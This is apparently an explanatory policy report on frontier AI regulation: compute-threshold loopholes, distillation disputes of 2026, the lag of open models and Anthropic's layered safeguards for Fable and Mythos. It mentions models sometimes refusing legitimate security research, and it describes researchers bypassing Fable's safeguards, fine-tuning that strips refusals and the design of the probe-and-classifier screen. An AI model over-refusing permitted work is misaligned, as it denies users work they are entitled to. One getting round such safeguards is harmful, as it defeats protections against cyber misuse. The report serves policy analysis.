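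Under the guidelines, a developer that keeps its training compute secret can make the rule stricter for firms that modify its model. If a firm cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, its threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this lowers the modifier's threshold tenfold, from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

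The two European thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company used only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test, and the first company never made a model above the threshold. Unless the Commission looks beyond that test, neither company appears to have the duties that normally apply to a model trained with that much compute.

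American law is less explicit. In both states, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the definition. On the natural reading, a firm does not become a frontier developer by adding 10²² FLOP to someone else's 10²⁶ FLOP model. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them. The original developer's duty is clearer. It must publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified version, and the largest developers must also explain how they decide what counts as substantial.

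Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower line, at 15% of the original compute. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that produces a measurable general improvement. Prediction error in the data they used varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% improvement. With error proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, the compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

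or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. This is a clearer basis than the Commission gives for one-third, and it would spare almost everyone who adapts a model for ordinary business. But it measures average performance on general text. A model's average error can barely change while it becomes much better at one dangerous task, and they acknowledge research in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved performance on particular tasks.

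The MIRI proposal instead sets a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. That is 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model and 0.1% of that used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The limit is therefore far stricter than the European test, but most fine-tuning that removes safeguards would still fall below it.

### Reusing and enlarging existing models

The second loophole covers three ways of learning from an earlier model: distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation. Kickstarting resembles distillation but applies to agents. The student starts by imitating a trained agent and can later surpass it. In one experiment, kickstarted agents needed about a tenth of the steps to match agents trained from scratch. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. Reported savings are 10 to 15 times for matching the old agent and two to five times for surpassing it.

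Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that model reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. This is probably too high as a general figure. They base it partly on student models being about a tenth the size of their teachers, but in one set of language-model experiments they plot, the best distilled models saved 60% of training compute, a factor of 2.5.

Even a small reduction in training compute can bring a model below a threshold it would otherwise narrowly exceed. A developer could also train a very large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model.

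The European guidelines, which appeared after their paper, partly address this. If a model learns from synthetic data that is not public, its provider must count the compute used to generate the data, including data it threw away. The provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Consider a teacher with 200 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that writes a trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. The student reads five trillion tokens in all. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6:

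- generating the data: 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion = 4 × 10²³ FLOP
- training the student: 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10²³ FLOP
- training the teacher: 10²⁶ FLOP, which does not count

The student's total is 1.3 × 10²⁴, or about an eighth of the European threshold. Without the exclusion, it would be ten times over.

Excluding the teacher's training compute makes sense because one teacher can produce hundreds of students, and adding the full amount to each would put even tiny models in the strictest class. A better rule might classify students by their capabilities, but a regulator can test those only after training.

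The American laws do place duties on the owner of an unreleased teacher model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, whether or not it plans to release it. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. But a student model below 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without the report the law requires for its teacher. New York's deleted clause would have covered the more expensive student models.

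In model expansion, the third loophole, a developer copies the weights of a small trained network into part of a larger one and then trains the whole network. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, training the small network took 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged network matched one trained from scratch while using about half as much compute. Reported savings range from 20% to 76%.

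Adding up the stages solves only part of this problem. Suppose a developer trains a small network with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then enlarges it and trains the result with another 4 × 10²⁴. European guidelines require the developer to count both stages, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. American wording about modifications to "a preceding foundation model" probably has the same effect. But if expansion halves the compute for a model that would otherwise need 1.5 × 10²⁵, the total for both stages is 7.5 × 10²⁴, and the model stays below the European threshold.

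Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the thresholds for models made in these ways, to a tenth for reused models and to between a half and a fifth for expanded ones. This would treat equally capable models more alike, but a regulator would need to set a separate discount for each technique and revise it as the technique improved. Ordinary progress in training methods has the same effect as expansion, but nobody has to declare it.

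| Route around the threshold | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fine-tunes its own model | counts in full | counts in full |
| Another firm fine-tunes the model | new provider only above a third of the original compute | apparently covered only if that firm itself used over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Distillation | private generated data counts; training the teacher does not | no specific rule |
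| Expansion | all stages count, but not the compute saved | all stages probably count, but not the compute saved |
| More inference by users | does not count | does not count |

### Trading training for inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought that the last loophole could undermine the whole approach. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he gave a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of compute, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

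effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute, or four extra orders of magnitude, has an effective level of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its effective level would exceed both the European and the American thresholds without any further training.

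Ord was concerned that someone could use 10,000 times the usual compute on a few important tasks, even though few people could afford to do so on every question. He acknowledged that many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute, but noted that developers were raising these limits quickly. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off.

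Ruiloba Portilla tested the claim on published results for four benchmarks. He sorted models by training compute and by the number of tokens they produced, then averaged the best scores in each group. For models from every period he examined, scores rose with extra tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

His clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The ratio is

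1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14

or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the post gives it as 1.4. Tokens also overstate the extra computation, since a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less for each token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as it does when developers balance size and data for the best result, the smaller model needs only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

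This example supports Ord's exchange rate. Each extra order of magnitude of inference tokens replaced about 0.86 orders of magnitude of training compute, slightly more than his 0.7. The disagreement is about how far the exchange can continue. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus suggest that a 10²⁴ model could not match a 10²⁷ model even with 10,000 times the inference.

Using more compute at inference could let a model trained below a legal threshold perform like one trained above it. Pistillo and Villalobos, drawing on earlier work by Villalobos, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, extra inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Even a hundredfold gain would bring a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to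 the level of one trained with 10²⁶, ten times the European threshold.

Training compute can still be used to identify the leading models, because models trained with more compute can also use extra inference and so stay ahead. But a government that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of unregulated hands would need a threshold low enough to allow for what inference can add, since a smaller model could reach that ability even if a bigger one would do better.

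Ruiloba Portilla also had few results for each combination of training compute, tokens and release date, and most training figures for closed models are estimates. The models he compared differed in more than compute. He did not study systems that produce many answers and select the best, the method OpenAI researchers used in 2021 to make a small GPT-3 model outscore a much larger one on math problems.

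The exchange rate also depends on the task. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher on every test in his comparison. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, extra tokens helped the larger model about five times as much as they helped the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, they helped the smaller model more. Results from two models with two settings each can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that no single exchange rate would suit every task.

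Inference compute is hard to include in a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. Ord objected that the law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. A developer of open weights does not know how much computation each user will use, and the same copy could be above the threshold one day and below it the next. He suggested a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that developers have trained to make good use of long reasoning. A regulator could apply that threshold before release but would need to decide which models qualify.

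### When inference produces training data

Ord's second route may be harder to block, because the extra inference takes place inside the developer's company and permanently improves the model. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go:

1. A network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program consults the network thousands of times while exploring possible continuations. This finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
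3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself in this way.
4. The network trains to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games.
5. The improved network replaces the old one, and the process starts again.

The search amplifies the network, and training distils the improvement back into it. A language model could do something similar by attempting a mathematics problem 100 times, keeping the correct solutions and training on them. It is unclear how well this would work for essays or business plans, where no program can check which attempts are good.

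Most of the computation can go into producing the examples. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes ten trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and its developer trains on the best trillion:

- writing the attempts: 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training on the best: 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

European providers have to count both, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁴, because the guidelines include discarded data. The guidelines exclude publicly accessible generated data, so a company could lower its total by publishing its examples. The American definitions mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but do not specify whether separate data generation counts. If it does not, the total would be less than a quarter as large.

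Conditions for this process are improving. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard collection of tests, for models above a given score, fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although his estimates varied widely with the method. He also found that developers were choosing smaller models and training them on more data than would be best for a fixed training budget, with model size relative to that optimum shrinking by about 40% a year. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps companies that want to generate large amounts of data, but also those that want to serve millions of customers. The figures therefore show that such training is becoming affordable, but they don't establish that developers are repeating the whole cycle.

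### Training in many places at once

Spreading a training run across several sites does not change a model's legal status, because the FLOP count includes every chip wherever it is, but it does make the run easier to hide. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates after every step, which favours one large building with very fast connections. Such a building uses a lot of electricity and is hard to conceal.

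Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that training can work with far less communication. In their method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In a test with eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The following year, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. That took about

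6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

which is above the MIRI proposal's threshold for monitoring but about 170 times below the European one.

Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for the MIRI proposal than for existing laws. The European and American rules depend mostly on companies reporting their own figures, and a company that sells a well-known model would find it hard to hide a run that needed thousands of chips. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP has to work against people who want to evade it. They would need about 260 H100 chips running for 90 days, and they could spread those chips across 26 sites with ten at each. Inspectors who looked only for large data centres would miss them, so enforcing a limit that low would require governments to track the chips.

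Forethought points out that inference is even easier to distribute than training, because separate requests need little or no communication with each other. If developers use a growing share of their compute for inference, it will be harder to tell from the largest data centers who has the most capable systems.

### A first filter and its alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the thresholds only select models for a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute suits this role because it lets regulators ignore the great majority of models. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had developed a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A small office can deal with that many, and a company whose model proves harmless loses little beyond the cost of testing and reporting.

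This defence works better for models above the compute threshold than for those below it. A European provider can correct a mistaken classification by showing that its large model is unexceptional. Nobody has to present evidence about a model below the threshold, so mistakes there can go unnoticed. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to correct those mistakes. That power is therefore an important part of the European scheme, and its absence is a gap in the American ones.

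In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. That view leads to rules for particular systems and uses, which can cover a scaffold even though it adds nothing to training compute. The AI Act also has some rules of this kind. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model may have duties as the provider of an AI system even if it never changes the weights. But under such rules regulators must deal with many more firms, and they may learn about a dangerous use only after it has begun.

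Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, with a trigger such as spending on research and development. A large developer could not escape its duties by distilling its best model, enlarging a small one or moving compute from pre-training to inference, because the duties would not depend on the compute behind any single model. This approach would also let regulators examine how a company uses its models internally.

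California and New York seem to have combined a company-based test with a compute threshold, since their strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But those duties still concern the company's frontier models, so the revenue test narrows the laws. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no special duties for a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it has never trained a model above the compute threshold. A rule based on the company alone could cover that model, but it would not cover a small group that downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them on a few dozen chips.

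## Distillation and the gap between leading developers and followers

Rules for frontier AI, whether they count training compute or company spending, are based on the assumption that only a few leading developers have models with the most dangerous abilities. If so, a government can protect people by overseeing those companies. The assumption is weaker if other developers can match the leaders a few months later, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is one way to do that cheaply. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Many of those developers publish their models' weights, which makes any abilities they copy available to anyone who downloads the models.

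### Why copying a solution costs less than finding one

The training data for distillation can be a plain list of questions and answers. Suppose a student model can hardly ever solve a certain geometry problem. The developer sends the problem to a stronger teacher model, which replies with 10,000 tokens of working, perhaps including a wrong turn that it notices and corrects. The developer checks the final answer and saves the solution. The student then learns to predict the solution one token at a time, as in pre-training, by reducing

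−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is token t of the teacher's solution, and π is the probability the student gave that token. One solution therefore supplies 10,000 small corrections.

In reinforcement learning, the student has to find a solution itself and often gets a single reward for the whole attempt. Distillation in effect applies the REINFORCE rule to the teacher's steps instead of the student's own, with the reward fixed at 1, so the student doesn't have to search for steps worth rewarding.

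That search can be most of the cost. Suppose a student with 32 billion parameters solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the teacher uses 37 billion parameters for each token:

- finding one success by trial and error: 1,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- having the teacher write a solution: 10,000 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 0.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP
- training the student on it: 10,000 × 6 × 32 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

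Trial and error takes about 240 times as much compute as the other two steps together. If the student already succeeded half the time, the two methods would take about the same amount of compute. If it never succeeded, it would learn nothing from the problem through this kind of reinforcement learning.

Copying has a drawback on long tasks because the student sees only situations the teacher got into. If the student makes a mistake the teacher would have avoided, its training data may contain no example of how to recover. Reinforcement learning lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes. Developers can combine the two methods, for example by using the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

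### DeepSeek-R1 and s1

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared the methods directly in its January 2025 paper on R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples they had prepared with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
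|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation gave better results on every test, by a wide margin on the harder mathematics. But reinforcement learning could do better with a model of that size than it did in these tests. Two months later, Alibaba reported 79.5% on AIME for QwQ-32B and credited the result to reinforcement learning on a larger scale. DeepSeek's researchers had written that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

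The s1 experiment, which Muennighoff and colleagues published the same month, used far less data. They collected a Google reasoning model's solutions to 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written. Fine-tuning a version of Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 afterward. It solved 17 when a program extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. A model trained on all 59,000 solutions solved 16, so the other 58,000 added very little.

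These results show that a strong model can learn a new way of working from very little data, but not that anyone can build a strong model this way. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which for this model comes to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The s1 run used at most about 1/280,000 of that compute. Its thousand solutions probably taught the model to use mathematics it had already learned, since so few could hardly have taught it the subject. Both experiments also relied on a teacher model that someone else had paid to develop, and they mostly tested problems whose answers a program can check.

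How much ability a student model keeps also depends on its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists AIME scores for models distilled from R1, which fall from 72.6% with 32 billion parameters to 28.9% with 1.5 billion. The smallest model still scored 83.9% on the easier MATH test, so a developer who looked only at that test would have overestimated how much of R1's ability had survived.

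### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned programming, tool use and agentic reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

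In June, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The think tank SCSP, which collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, points out that they are a company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those limits.

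The US government endorsed the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. The White House planned to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

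In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also objected to DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

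The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

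The agencies recommended, among other things, that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could make copied data less useful, but a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The measure is also harder to apply to a widely used model, because a request for a worked solution looks much the same from a student as from a competitor.

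### Kimi K3

The gap between followers and leaders looked smallest when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, between the White House memo and the advisory. K3 came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It beat both in a website programming test by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described developers as dazzled. Moonshot's technical report, however, put K3 slightly behind the two American models overall, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The company published the weights later that month and said a new architecture produced 2.5 times as much "intelligence" per unit of compute.

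The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much wider gap in cybersecurity. The British and American government institutes that test AI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks of the most serious kind, while K3 produced no attacks of that kind. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

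Distillation may explain this weakness, as the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests, because American companies block many such requests and a student model can't copy answers its teacher never gave. But too little practice on long tasks could produce the same scores, and the evaluation did not examine how Moonshot trained the model.

### How much distillation explains

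Epoch AI asked how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) combined. A follower could make up for having less compute by inventing better methods, working out the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubted that the first two would close the gap, because leaders also have talented researchers and can copy followers, especially when the followers publish their work.

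The third option favours followers, and Epoch AI guessed that it could reduce compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. The models distilled from R1 appeared to save orders of magnitude of compute on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA, so savings on one test don't reliably predict savings on others. A better example may be Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. But distillation was only part of its training, so the saving from distillation alone could be much smaller.

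The volumes that Anthropic reported differ widely between companies. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the roughly 4 billion needed to distil R1 into a Qwen model. So little data seems unlikely to be the core of DeepSeek's strategy, unless the company collected much more elsewhere, as the advisory alleges. But the s1 result suggests that even a small amount could matter, because a few good examples can have a large effect on a narrow skill.

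Epoch AI reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open language models, thinks 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. But he points out that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings. A company that distilled Claude would therefore probably still have to build training environments and pay to run reinforcement learning in them.

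Ordinary progress also reduces the compute that followers need. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 148 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, scored 150 with about 11 times as much compute, by a speculative estimate. Some of the difference in compute may come from distillation, but methods improved in those months and Moonshot's engineers made advances of their own. SCSP, which strongly criticizes the Chinese campaigns, concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate these causes.

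The agencies' word "core" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports. A fourfold saving in compute would be extremely valuable to a company with a tenth of a leader's compute, but the company would still have to close a 2.5-fold gap by other means. Stopping distillation entirely would probably slow followers but not stop them.

### Familiar tests and unfamiliar work

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, looks very different on different tests. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not reply to a request for comment. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

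| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

On the first two tests, GLM-5.2 was level with one of its suspected teachers. On PortBench, which no developer could have practised on, it was 19 points behind that model and 36 behind the other. Differences in test difficulty explain part of this contrast, since all three models scored near the maximum in mathematics and had little room to differ. But we would also expect this pattern if followers had trained heavily on the kinds of problems in public tests. It also fits distillation, in which a student model learns most about the situations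 in its examples.

### Measuring the lag in months

Because scores are hard to compare, researchers often measure the gap in time. For each benchmark, *How far behind are open models* sets a series of scores, usually five points apart, and records when the first closed model and the first open model reached each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the paper puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, but notes that errors by the firms hosting open models may inflate the private-test figure.

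Other estimates fall within much the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of its own. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and British testers compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
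| CAISI, April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | long simulated attack | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |

The trend in the lag is less clear than its range. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, whereas *How far behind are open models* found that the lag in general capabilities had grown since R1. Epoch AI's latest cyber figure is higher than most of UK AISI's, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't establish that the gap has widened again.

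All these figures measure past progress. If the lag is six months, today's best open model matches the best closed model of six months ago, but an open model won't necessarily match today's best closed model six months from now. UK AISI makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in cybersecurity in April 2026. Three months later, Kimi K3 failed to produce a single attack of the most serious kind, which suggests that some advances take longer than average to copy. Leading developers can also keep their strongest models private, which prevents followers from distilling them.

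### Whether safeguards travel with ability

A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contain refusals, and a developer who wants the teacher's skills has little reason to keep them. The student also cannot acquire the separate checks that run on the teacher's servers. Anthropic therefore argued that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

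Evaluations of the suspected students mostly agree with this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack as an agent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The non-profit SaferAI reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two evaluations may differ because models are less likely to refuse requests that sound like ordinary technical work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

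None of these tests isolates the effect of distillation. They compare companies that made different decisions about safety, and nobody outside Z.ai or Moonshot knows how much either model learned from a teacher model. A developer who distills a model could also add refusal training afterwards. Z.ai took some precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3, and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But once the weights are public, users can remove refusals with a little fine-tuning.

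### What a lag of some months is worth

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. When a closed model can find a new class of software flaw, defenders with access to it can look for those flaws in their own systems before an open model gives everyone the same ability. Early government testing adds to this time. If officials see a closed model 30 days before its release and an open model matches it four months after that release, they have about five months to act on what they find.

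A five-month lag may be long enough to repair a popular browser, but many hospitals and factories run equipment that takes years to replace. Defenders sometimes have far less time than the lag suggests. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was months behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after developers had published the fixes but before users received them.

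Followers' models also tend to be cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. An attacker who can afford many attempts with a cheaper model may not need the best one.

A policy that oversees only the leaders can give warning of a dangerous ability and some time to prepare, but it does not control the developers who reproduce it. The voluntary American scheme for testing models before release reportedly excludes open models, and New York removed distillation from its law. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each took less than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well under the threshold for the strictest duties in European law. Kimi K3 is much larger and may be above that threshold.

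## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model behind two sets of safeguards

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can sell the same model to different customers with different limits. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations have to apply for it. Fable is safer because of the wrapper around the model, not because of its weights.

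Outside the guarded fields, the two products perform almost identically. On a test of scientific work by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

### From Mythos Preview to a public model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a small group of companies and organisations that defend important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic was concerned about the model's skill at attacking software. Bruce Schneier reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two.

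At that stage, safety depended mostly on choosing who could use the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company in the programme, reported that the Preview lacked the additional safeguards of public models. Even without them, the model sometimes refused legitimate security research, but not consistently.

Anthropic released the first public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, together with Mythos 5 for its approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release. Anthropic said it had since built better safeguards, and that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of staff working on them.

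Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

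Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers had crossed the boundary as Anthropic drew it but gained nothing they couldn't have gotten from other models.

### What keeps Fable and Mythos apart

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes how Fable's cybersecurity safeguards handle a request:

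1. A probe, which is a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the request.
3. If the system blocks the request, an older and less capable model usually answers instead.

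In version 5.2, most applications send blocked cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The classifiers also screen for distillation attempts. Anthropic weighted the cybersecurity training data towards long agentic tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

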